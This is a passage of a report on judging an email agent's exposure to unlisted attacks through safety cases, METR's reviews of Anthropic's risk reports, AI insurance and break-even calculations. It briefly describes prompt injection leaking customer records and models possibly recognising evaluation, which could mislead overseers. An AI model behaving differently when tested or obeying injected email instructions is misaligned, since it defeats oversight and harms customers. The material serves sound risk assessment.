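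Safety case writers may refute a defeater with evidence, or change the system or the argument. If they can do neither, they record the defeater as a residual doubt and say why they consider the risk acceptable or unavoidable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that when investigation confirms a defeater, the affected part of the case counts as unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby think no single number can express confidence in a case. A reader should look at the support for it, the challenges to it and the doubts that remain.

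*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* builds on their work and describes four kinds of doubt. The email company could record one of each:

| Kind of doubt | What it concerns | Example from the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the conclusion follows | The total of 400 records assumes that only one attack succeeds |
| Evidential | Whether the evidence is good enough | Staff knew about every shutdown drill in advance |
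| Interior | Whether a valid step is sound in this setting | The counter limits queries, but one query may return several records |
| Contextual | Whether outside conditions will change | Criminals may trade lists of the company's customers |

The entry about queries is the most urgent. If one query can return 50 records, the limit allows 10,000 records an hour, and the company should fix this before release instead of accepting it. For each doubt it does accept, the company should also record who accepted it and what observation would reopen the question.

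Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive steps, in which the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. This standard is hard to meet, but it exposes hidden assumptions. For example, the step from "known attacks rarely succeed" to "future attacks will rarely succeed" isn't deductive. To make it deductive, the company would have to add the premise that future attackers will resemble its testers, which it knows is false.

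The company can record in its safety case a general doubt that an unknown attack may defeat the limit, the alarm or the shutdown, even though it can't record a specific defeater that nobody has thought of. It should never mark this doubt as resolved, however many months pass without an incident.

### Arguing for a conclusion already wanted

The people who write a company's safety case usually want the product to go ahead, and a long argument can make a decision look better founded than it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

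Feakins and colleagues report a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that he is describing "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision, whereas a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. This reply dismisses his objection too quickly. The Nimrod's safety case came from military aviation, one of the fields with the most experience of safety cases, and that experience didn't prevent wishful thinking.

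The email company can do two things about this. It can fix the top claim before it sees any test results, so that nobody can change 500 to 5,000 if the results are worse than hoped. It can also pay someone outside the project to write the counter-case, with a bonus for each defeater that forces a change.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but writes in a personal capacity. She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check the claims in a structured case. This is persuasive for questions that nobody yet knows how to measure. But "at most 200 records an hour" is precise enough to check, and the company would be wrong to skip that check because other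 questions are harder.

### Whether the list of hazards is complete

Every safety case depends on a list of things that could go wrong, and no one can prove that the list is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) at least states this assumption openly. It includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the main claims in its argument about misalignment, so readers can dispute that claim directly.

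The email company can reduce its dependence on a complete list but can't remove it. For leaked records, it needs a complete list of the agent's routes to the database, which is much shorter than a list of attacks. But its top claim covers only leaked records. The agent could satisfy that claim and still promise refunds the company doesn't owe, or ignore a customer who reports a stolen card. Leaking even one record could also endanger someone if an abusive former partner asks for it, and a limit of 500 records doesn't address that. The company needs a separate claim for each unacceptable loss in its threat model, and the manager should see a list of the losses no claim covers.

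### Borrowing the form without the hazard analysis

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the work that normally comes before it. Safety engineers identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, decide which remaining risks to tolerate, and build the safety case from these steps. They begin when development begins and continue until the system is retired. In the AI literature, researchers mostly start with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash.

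They also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. One influential definition covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

Much of this criticism is fair. The example by Clymer and colleagues continues long after release, but it barely covers decisions made during training. But Feakins and colleagues' own example starts with two hazards taken from the existing AI literature, so it doesn't show how an analyst would discover others. They also expect that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to advanced AI.

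The email company can answer the criticism because it designed its restrictions around losses it had already identified, but a company that buys a finished agent and writes its safety case in the week before launch can't.

British safety regulation requires more than meeting a fixed threshold. Operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop only when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If the email company made 2% of its records fake instead of 1%, the alarm would probably go off within about 150 records, and the estimated loss would fall from 400 to 250. If this change takes a day's work, the company should make it, even though 400 is already below its limit.

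### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's report is a good test of these objections because an outside group has examined its argument. In an earlier pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but "not fully negligible". METR reviewed the pilot too.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic explicitly addresses unknown problems. It claims that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". It gives four lines of argument for this, and rates each as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. One possible shared flaw is that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which could mislead Anthropic both in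 its current assessment and in its experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this awareness among the report's limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

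This supports the complaint by Collman and two colleagues that existing frameworks imply too much confidence, at least for one prominent report. It also shows why a reviewer should examine the argument even when the conclusion seems right. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, the conclusion stops holding when the models improve, and Anthropic is working to improve them. The email company also relies on something its agent can't do, but that limit comes from the agent's access, which the company controls. A better model can't reach more records unless someone grants it access or it finds a flaw in the restriction.

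The review also gave outsiders information missing from the public report. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it on the internal report alone, so even a modest review can change how much weight a sub-claim deserves.

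Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. But because Anthropic had a veto, readers can't be sure they would have seen a more damaging review.

METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, about AI that automates research, show the benefits and drawbacks of giving reviewers more access. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR's reviewers had extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed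 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Redaction on this scale makes that much harder, although readers at least know from the disclosure how much they are taking on trust.

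The email company has fewer secrets to protect, so it can give its reviewer the whole case. The reviewer should ask which sub-claim most supports the conclusion, and whether the company's checks would have revealed a worse result. To test the checks, the reviewer could plant a fault in a copy of the system that holds only fake records, for example by raising the hourly limit from 200 to 2,000 without telling the people who check the configuration. If they still report a limit of 200, their earlier reports are very weak evidence.

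## What insurance can and cannot do

According to the safety case, the email company still faces the risk that an unknown attack could expose about 400 customer records before the agent stops. The company could pay an insurer to bear part of the cost. The insurer's price may also indicate how risky it considers the agent, and it can require safeguards as a condition of cover. Insurers don't always do all three. For example, a policy might pay in full even though the insurer set the price without asking about the agent.

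### Pricing an attack that nobody can name

An insurer doesn't need a list of attacks. It needs to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a schematic formula, which can be shortened to

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is what an incident costs, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The adjustments account for the system's design, the sector, and the possibility that many customers will claim at once. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so benefits from demand for it.

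Suppose each leaked record costs the email company £200 in legal fees, notifications and compensation. If the agent can leak at most 500 records, the worst case is £100,000. With a 4% chance of such a leak each year, the expected loss is £4,000. The insurer has hardly any past claims to check the 4% against, so it adds half as much again for uncertainty. If it also keeps a quarter of the premium for costs and profit, it charges

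£6,000 / 0.75 = £8,000

Until claims data exist, Trout and colleagues would use red teaming to find how severe losses could be, and tests under expected conditions to estimate how often they would occur. The insurer then has the same problem as the company, because an engineer can check the limits on severity but can learn little from tests about how often an adaptive attacker will succeed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from agents' observed behaviour, which would help most with accidents, because accidents tend to recur at a steady rate.

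Insurers have sometimes priced a new danger well. Early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, unlike a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. But reactors changed slowly, while the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. An insurer's data may therefore describe agents that nobody uses any more.

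The contract protects the insurer from its own bad estimates. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays first, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay. Exclusions remove certain causes or types of loss from cover, and conditions require the customer to do something, such as keep logs. If the unrestricted agent leaked all of the million records it can access, the loss would be £200 million, but an insurer could still sell a policy with a £1 million limit. The insurer would then pay at most £1 million whatever the attack, and the company would bear the other £199 million of a full leak. So an insurer's willingness to cover an agent doesn't mean it finds the agent's worst case tolerable.

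### One flaw and a thousand claims

Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times. Correlated losses strike many organisations at once because they share a cause, such as the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected total is $10 million a year whether or not the losses are independent. If they are, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, is

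√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

If all the losses come from a single flaw in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Suppose the insurer holds enough capital for a bad year, and its investors want an 8% annual return on that capital:

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
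| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | About $100 million |
| Capital for a bad year | $20 million, enough in all but about one year in 500 | $1 billion |
| Return for investors | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Premium per firm, before other costs | $11,600 | $90,000 |

Each firm's own risk is the same in both columns. Hardly any firm would pay $90,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, so the insurer would probably refuse to offer the policy or exclude the shared flaw from it.

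Even a small shared risk makes total losses much more variable. If 0.9 percentage points of each firm's risk are independent and 0.1 points come from a common flaw, the standard deviation is still about $32 million, ten times what it would be if all the risk were independent. Insuring more firms doesn't help, because the flaw would affect them too.

Real customers share models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), a law firm's blog post, warns insurers of "unmodelled risk" concentrated around a few such suppliers. A court ruling can also cause correlated losses, because if it makes companies liable for a certain kind of harm, it affects every policy that covers that harm.

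The restricted email agent's losses should be less correlated with those of an insurer's other customers than the losses of an agent that relies on its model to refuse malicious requests. The same hostile email might mislead both agents, but the restricted agent's loss also depends on a database account that no other company shares.

Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would protect the insurer but could remove much of the coverage the email company wants. If a model obeys a hidden instruction, the insurer could blame the model, while the company could blame its own configuration. Settling the dispute would require detailed logs, and Trout and colleagues concede that without them, such exclusions only shift the uncertainty from writing the policy to settling the claim.

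### The end of silent cover

Until recently, most business policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" coverage to the way ordinary policies covered hacking losses by accident 20 years ago, until insurers excluded those losses and sold cyber insurance separately.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

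| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under products liability cover |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", which includes the email agent.

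The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. But an insurer may file for an exclusion only to have it available. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own.

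W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. The law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would include a spam filter, and CSIS adds that the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use", so a claimant might trigger it just by asserting that AI was involved. Jones Day expects policyholders to resist such broad readings, since courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and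 uncertainty".

The general liability exclusions matter less for the email company's main risk than the headlines suggest. The insurer Chubb, in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, considers a nearly identical case, in which a prompt injection makes a chatbot disclose customer information, and expects a cyber policy to respond first. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. But Jeziorski (2026), in a broker's opinion piece titled *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, describes sweeping AI exclusions in cyber renewals too. In the UK, Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association has warned that common clauses in cyber policies may cover AI unintentionally (Insurance Times, 2026). A company that relies on such a clause could lose its cover at the next renewal.

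Other failures of the agent fall under other policies. If it promises a refund the company doesn't owe, the company would probably claim on its professional liability policy, and Jeziorski says insurers increasingly deny such claims. If the agent does damage without an attacker, coverage may depend on how the policy defines a "user". CSIS says that if the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent's actions. ISO is also drafting exclusions specifically for agents. The company should therefore check which policy, if any, would pay for each unacceptable loss in its threat model.

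### Specialist policies and their conditions

A few insurers sell explicit AI cover. Munich Re's aiSure, available since 2018, pays when a model performs worse than a level the insurer and customer have agreed. Such cover suits accidents better than attacks, because a single attack can do serious harm while barely changing the model's measured performance. If the email agent handles 2,999 of a day's 3,000 messages correctly but leaks 500 records in reply to the other one, its accuracy that day is still 99.97%.

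Armilla insures against inaccurate outputs, underperformance and regulatory violations for up to $25 million per customer. Armilla's backers include Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). AIUC's coverage limit is $50 million.

Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, comes close to what the email company needs. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, the policy covers third parties' claims over AI errors and unintended disclosure of protected information, in uses such as customer service chatbots. Testudo will not insure AI developers or vendors that customise models. AXA XL's AI extension to cyber cover, by contrast, is for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for users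 of services such as ChatGPT.

Testudo's policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so if a customer discovered an old leak in two years' time, the company would still need to have cover then. Testudo also promises not to carry out invasive audits. Buyers will like that, but an insurer that doesn't examine the agent can hardly charge a company less for restricting the agent's database account.

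AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is more demanding. Trout and colleagues compare it with the international standard ISO 42001 (from a standards body unrelated to the Insurance Services Office), NIST's risk framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI. AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that sets minimum scores for a system, in tests repeated every quarter. It also prescribes technical safeguards against false outputs, for example, such as citations for users. Under ISO 42001, which never mentions false outputs, organisations only have to define and document how they verify their systems.

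Trout and colleagues admit that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others and doesn't cover controls at the model's developer. They also disclose the conflict of interest. Quarterly revision would add newly published attacks to the tests within months instead of years, but the tests would still consist of attacks that are already known.

### Whether cyber insurers improved security

Many people hope that insurers will act as private regulators of AI. People had the same hope for cyber insurance. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, from 2006, predicted that premium discounts and standards of insurability would push organisations towards better security.

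This largely failed, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS summarises. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, so a strict insurer risked losing customers to a lax one. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals.

Trout and colleagues accept that researchers are generally sceptical, but offer some counter-evidence. They compare the quarter of large American cyber insurers that paid out the smallest share of their premiums with the quarter that paid out the largest. The gap between the two groups' shares widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They infer that careful insurers chose better customers and helped them avoid losses.

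This is weak evidence. The insurers are sorted by their results, so some would look much better than others even if the only difference were luck, and the gap would widen in a year of large losses. An insurer can also pay out less by picking customers who were already careful, which doesn't make anyone safer. The same doubt applies to a German survey in which losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy.

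Insurers eventually agreed on some minimum controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think that earlier agreement might have reduced the surge in ransomware. This record suggests that insurers can spread a safeguard once they know it works and can check it cheaply. A limit on which records an agent can read would be a good candidate. Insurers are much less likely to discover a new safeguard, or to require one that their competitors don't.

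### Moral hazard and harm to customers

Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its losses, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a program that checks the agent's outgoing replies costs £1,000 a year and cuts the expected annual loss from £4,000 to £2,000. An uninsured company should buy the program, because it saves £1,000 a year on average after paying for it. A fully insured company has no financial reason to buy it unless the insurer cuts the premium by more than £1,000 or requires the program.

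A deductible restores some of the incentive. With a £60,000 deductible on the £100,000 loss, the company bears 60% of the expected loss. The program then saves it £1,200 a year, which is just enough to justify the cost.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only where insurers' efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) similarly finds, in a mathematical model, that insurance raises spending on protection only under certain conditions. Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because a firm with £5 million in assets has little financial reason to care whether it causes £5 million or £200 million of damage, while an insurer with more at stake would care. Trout doubts that such insurance will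 emerge without government intervention, and proposes a narrow legal duty for leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes.

The email company's customers depend on insurance they did not choose. Liability cover helps ensure there is money to compensate them, but usually only if the company is legally responsible, and it cannot make a leaked address secret again.

The company may also recover little from its model's developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid £30,000 in that period could recover at most £30,000, even if a flaw in the model cost it £100,000. Other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims.

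How much the insurer pays can depend on how it counts losses. Suppose one malicious wording causes three leaks of £100,000 each, and the policy has a £25,000 deductible and a £150,000 limit per event. If the leaks count as one event, the insurer pays £150,000. If they count as three, it pays £225,000. Billions of dollars in insurance payments once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues expect the question to be harder for AI, because it is difficult to tell from the time and place of two failures whether they are related.

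### Losses beyond any policy limit

Available cover is too small for the largest risks. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic is paying a single copyright settlement of $1.5 billion from its own funds.

Governments and insurers faced a similar shortage with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States divides liability for a reactor accident into layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, reactor operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, including a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) for the leading developers. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful.

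CSIS supports a government backstop but points out where the comparison with nuclear power fails. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, and an accident happens in one place. A flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. This is a strong objection to copying the nuclear insurance system for companies that use AI, but it matters less for a mutual insurer of AI developers, who are even fewer than reactor operators.

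A developers' mutual would have only a handful of members, so it could spread little risk, especially if their models shared a flaw. It would also need to inspect its members closely, but they might withhold information from one another. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from one of METR's reviews to avoid helping competitors. If the government paid for the largest losses without demanding safeguards in return, it would also create moral hazard. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened with American terrorism insurance.

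### Reading a quote, an exclusion or a refusal

Insurers are often guessing too. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, cited by CSIS, the organisers said most responses reflected "views and opinions rather than data". The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, says the main obstacles to insuring generative AI are very large possible losses, high average losses, and customers knowing more about their systems than insurers do. Only some of these problems are specific to the agent being insured.

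| The insurer's response | What the company learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| A quote | What it would cost to transfer this much loss, on these terms | Whether the agent is safe, or how large its worst case is |
| An exclusion | That it will bear this loss itself, unless another policy covers it | Whether the insurer thinks this agent is dangerous |
| A refusal | That this insurer doesn't want the risk at a price it could charge | Whether the reason is the agent, a lack of data, or too many other customers with the same model |

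A low quote may come from a low limit, a broad exclusion or an insurer trying to win business. The company can learn more by requesting two quotes with the same limit, deductible and exclusions, one for the restricted agent and one for the unrestricted version. If the prices are the same, the insurer has given no weight to the restrictions. If the insurer charges far more for the unrestricted agent, the company has an outside estimate of what its restrictions are worth, and the insurer will lose money if that estimate is wrong.

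A refusal can be just as informative if the insurer gives a specific reason. If the reason is that the agent's database account can read every customer's record, the company has learned of a fault it should fix whether or not it buys insurance. The company learns nothing about its agent if the insurer simply doesn't cover AI.

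## Weighing the evidence and deciding

The manager deciding whether to approve the email agent may now have a threat model, the results of a bounty, a safety case and an insurance quote. Each is evidence about a different question, and each can mislead in a different way. The costs in pounds come from the earlier examples.

| Method | Question it answers | What the company learns about unlisted attacks | Cost | How it can mislead |
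|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world threat modelling | Which losses could the agent cause, and what prevents them? | Which barriers would remain if an unknown method succeeded | A few days of staff time, and more after each new tool | A loss that nobody thought of has no tree, and nothing marks the gap |
| Bug bounty | How hard is it to break this exact version? | Roughly how much work people like the participants would need to find one | About £48,000 for 600 paid hours, plus prizes | Nobody wins because few skilled people tried |
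| Safety case | Does the evidence support the claim? | Whether the claim still follows without the tests of known attacks | Several weeks of writing, plus an outside reviewer | A long document makes a decision already taken look well founded |
| Insurance | What will someone else charge to bear part of the loss? | Whether a policy would pay for one, and up to what limit | About £8,000 a year | The company takes an offer of cover as a verdict on the agent |

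None of the four gives a reliable probability that an unlisted attack will succeed, so a manager who insists on that number will never decide.

The company should use the methods in the order of the table, because each needs results from those before it. The threat model shows which barriers matter, so the company knows what the bounty should pay for. The bounty supplies evidence about those barriers for the safety case. The safety case gives the largest loss the company expects if the barriers hold, which it needs to choose an insurance limit. If it bought insurance first, it might choose £1 million of cover for an agent that could lose £200 million.

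Some results also lead back to earlier steps. If a participant in the bounty finds a new way to get data out, the analyst has to add it to the threat model. If the person writing the counter-case notices that nobody has tested the hourly counter, the counter becomes a target for the next bounty. A company that can afford only one method should choose threat modelling, which costs little and leads directly to limits on what the agent can do.

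The four methods can also fail together. If the threat model leaves out a loss, the bounty won't pay anyone to cause it, the safety case won't contain a claim about it, and the company won't ask an insurer to cover it. Four favourable results are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

### Limit the worst case before comparing averages

The usual way to decide is to compare the benefit of deployment with the expected loss. This works for accidents, but for attacks the probability is the least reliable number in the calculation, and a low enough estimate of it can make the benefit outweigh any worst case.

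The company should therefore first decide the largest loss it is prepared to cause and reject every design that could exceed that limit. This step doesn't require estimating probabilities. The limit depends on how much the company could pay and how much loss it may fairly impose on its customers. The company then compares expected losses only among the remaining designs.

Taken literally, this rule would reject almost everything, because enough simultaneous failures can defeat any set of limits, so the company has to say which failures it counts. It might assume that any attack on the model succeeds and that any one other barrier also fails. It would then record the simultaneous failure of two of the other barriers as a risk it accepts without an upper limit. This leaves a gap, but there are few enough barriers that engineers can look for flaws that could defeat two of them together.

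### A worked example

Suppose an American company has an email agent that saves it $300,000 a year. The agent receives 100 hostile emails a year, and tests suggest that each has a 0.1% chance of success. All of these numbers are invented. The company should expect

100 × 0.001 = 0.1 compromises a year

If each compromise costs $5 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, which is $200,000 more than the agent saves. If limits outside the model hold the damage from each compromise to $50,000, the expected loss falls to $5,000 a year and the agent saves the company a net $295,000 a year.

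The managers might not notice that the unlimited design loses money. The chance that all 100 emails fail is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so in about nine years out of ten the agent would appear to have earned its full $300,000.

Now suppose attackers find a method that works half the time, so that 50 of the 100 emails succeed:

| Design | Expected loss at the tested rate | Loss if half the emails succeed |
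|---|---|---|
| $5 million per compromise | $500,000 | $5 million to $250 million |
| $50,000 per compromise | $5,000 | $2.5 million |
| $50,000 per compromise, stopped after three | About $5,000 | $150,000 |

The range in the first row depends on whether the first attacker takes everything worth stealing. In the last row, the company also loses the agent's savings once the agent stops. If the emails arrive evenly and attackers have the method from the start of the year, the third compromise comes after about six emails, or 22 days. By then the agent has saved $18,000, so the company ends the year $132,000 worse off.

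Nobody knows how likely such a method is. But the company can calculate how likely it would have to be before the agent stopped being worth having:

break-even chance = gain in an ordinary year / (gain in an ordinary year + net loss in a bad year)

The next table uses the lower figure of $5 million for the unlimited design, which is generous to it.

| Design | Tested success rate | Ordinary year | Bad year | Break-even chance of a bad year |
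|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.1% | –$200,000 | –$4.7 million | None, since it already loses money |
| Unlimited | 0.01% | $250,000 | –$4.7 million | 5% |
| Limited | 0.1% | $295,000 | –$2.2 million | 11.8% |
| Limited | 0.01% | $299,500 | –$2.2 million | 12.0% |
| Limited, stopped after three | 0.1% | $295,000 | –$132,000 | 69% |

For the limited design, making the model ten times as hard to mislead raises the break-even chance only from 11.8% to 12.0%, while stopping after three compromises raises it to 69%. The tested success rate matters a great deal only for the unlimited design, where the whole decision depends on it. That dependence is risky because a single new attack method can make the tested rate irrelevant.

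The example overstates how quickly the company could stop the agent. The company can count only the compromises it notices, so if it notices half of them, about six will occur before it counts three, costing $300,000. An attacker could also send all 100 emails within a minute. If staff take half an hour to react, 50 may succeed before anyone stops the agent, and the loss returns to $2.5 million. This is another reason to limit the rate of all the agent's activity and to have it stop automatically.

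### Going beyond break-even

An agent can be worth having and still impose more risk than necessary. The British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" calls for reducing such risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a program that checks outgoing replies costs $12,000 a year and would reduce the expected loss by $4,000. A company that only compared the cost with the expected savings would not buy it. Under the British principle, it probably should, because a cost of three times the benefit may not count as grossly disproportionate. If the program cost $200,000, the company could reasonably refuse.

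This principle fits best when other people bear the risk, as the email company's customers do. They have no share in the $300,000, so it is fair to ask the company to spend more than a strict comparison would require. But someone still has to estimate the benefit, and nobody can do that well for unlisted attacks. Some of the best controls, such as removing a permission the agent never uses, cost so little that the company doesn't need an estimate to justify them.

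### Harm that nobody can undo

The company can correct a wrong refund, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's address. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, points out that an organisation can't reverse a data transfer by itself once another organisation has the data. Any remedy then depends on cooperation, contracts or the courts, which are all much slower than an agent.

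For harms like this, precaution is a better rule than expected loss. The company keeps the agent from causing the harm even without evidence that the harm is likely, for example by never giving addresses to the model that writes replies. Where the agent must still be able to take an action, Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods for transactions, during which a person can step in.

A precautionary rule against any chance of irreversible harm would not help the company decide, because it would also forbid the existing service, where employees read out addresses to persuasive callers. It makes more sense to ask whether the agent makes such harm possible in new ways or on a larger scale. Keeping the existing service may also cause irreversible harm if customers with stolen cards wait two days for an answer.

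### When waiting is worth its cost

Delay makes sense if the company expects to learn something that could change its decision, and if the information is worth more than the delay costs. Suppose the American company isn't sure that its automatic stop works. It thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 20% chance that attackers will have the new method this year. If the stop works, the agent's expected value for the year is

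0.8 × $295,000 – 0.2 × $132,000 = $209,600

If it doesn't work, the value is

0.8 × $295,000 – 0.2 × $2,200,000 = –$204,000

The expected value of releasing the agent without a test is 80% of the first figure plus 20% of the second, or about $127,000. Testing the stop and releasing the agent only if the stop works raises the expected value to about $168,000. The test is therefore worth roughly $41,000, and more if the company can repair a faulty stop. A two-week delay would cost about $11,500 in lost savings, so the company should wait for the test. A three-month delay would cost $75,000, more than this information alone is worth.

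By the same reasoning, a company using the limited design would gain little by postponing the release until a more resistant model appears. Even a model against which attacks succeed a tenth as often would reduce the expected loss by only $4,500 a year. The company also cannot prove that all attacks are known, however long it waits, so delaying until it has such proof is in effect refusing to deploy the agent.

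### Where a risk score belongs

Many organisations want to reduce these considerations to one risk score. Two papers from 2026 give such a score very different roles.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, describe software that checks every action an agent proposes. The action has to satisfy all the hard rules, which cover identity, tools, data, budget, human approval and record-keeping, among other things. The software then favours the permitted actions with the highest value of

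usefulness – λ × risk – γ × cost

where λ and γ determine how heavily risk and cost count. A low risk score can't make a forbidden action acceptable. Risk does a little more than rank the permitted actions, however, because the software also rejects any action whose score exceeds a ceiling.

Tripathi and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying each threat category's likelihood by its impact and by the share of the threat that remains after controls, then adding up the results. If two controls each stop 90% of attacks, the share left is 10% of 10%, or 1%. This assumes that the controls fail independently. If one trick defeats both, every attack that uses it gets through.

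An attack outside the listed categories adds nothing to the score, so the score is too low. In this design, the software may then choose a worse permitted action or allow one whose score should have exceeded the ceiling, but a wrong score won't make it break a hard rule.

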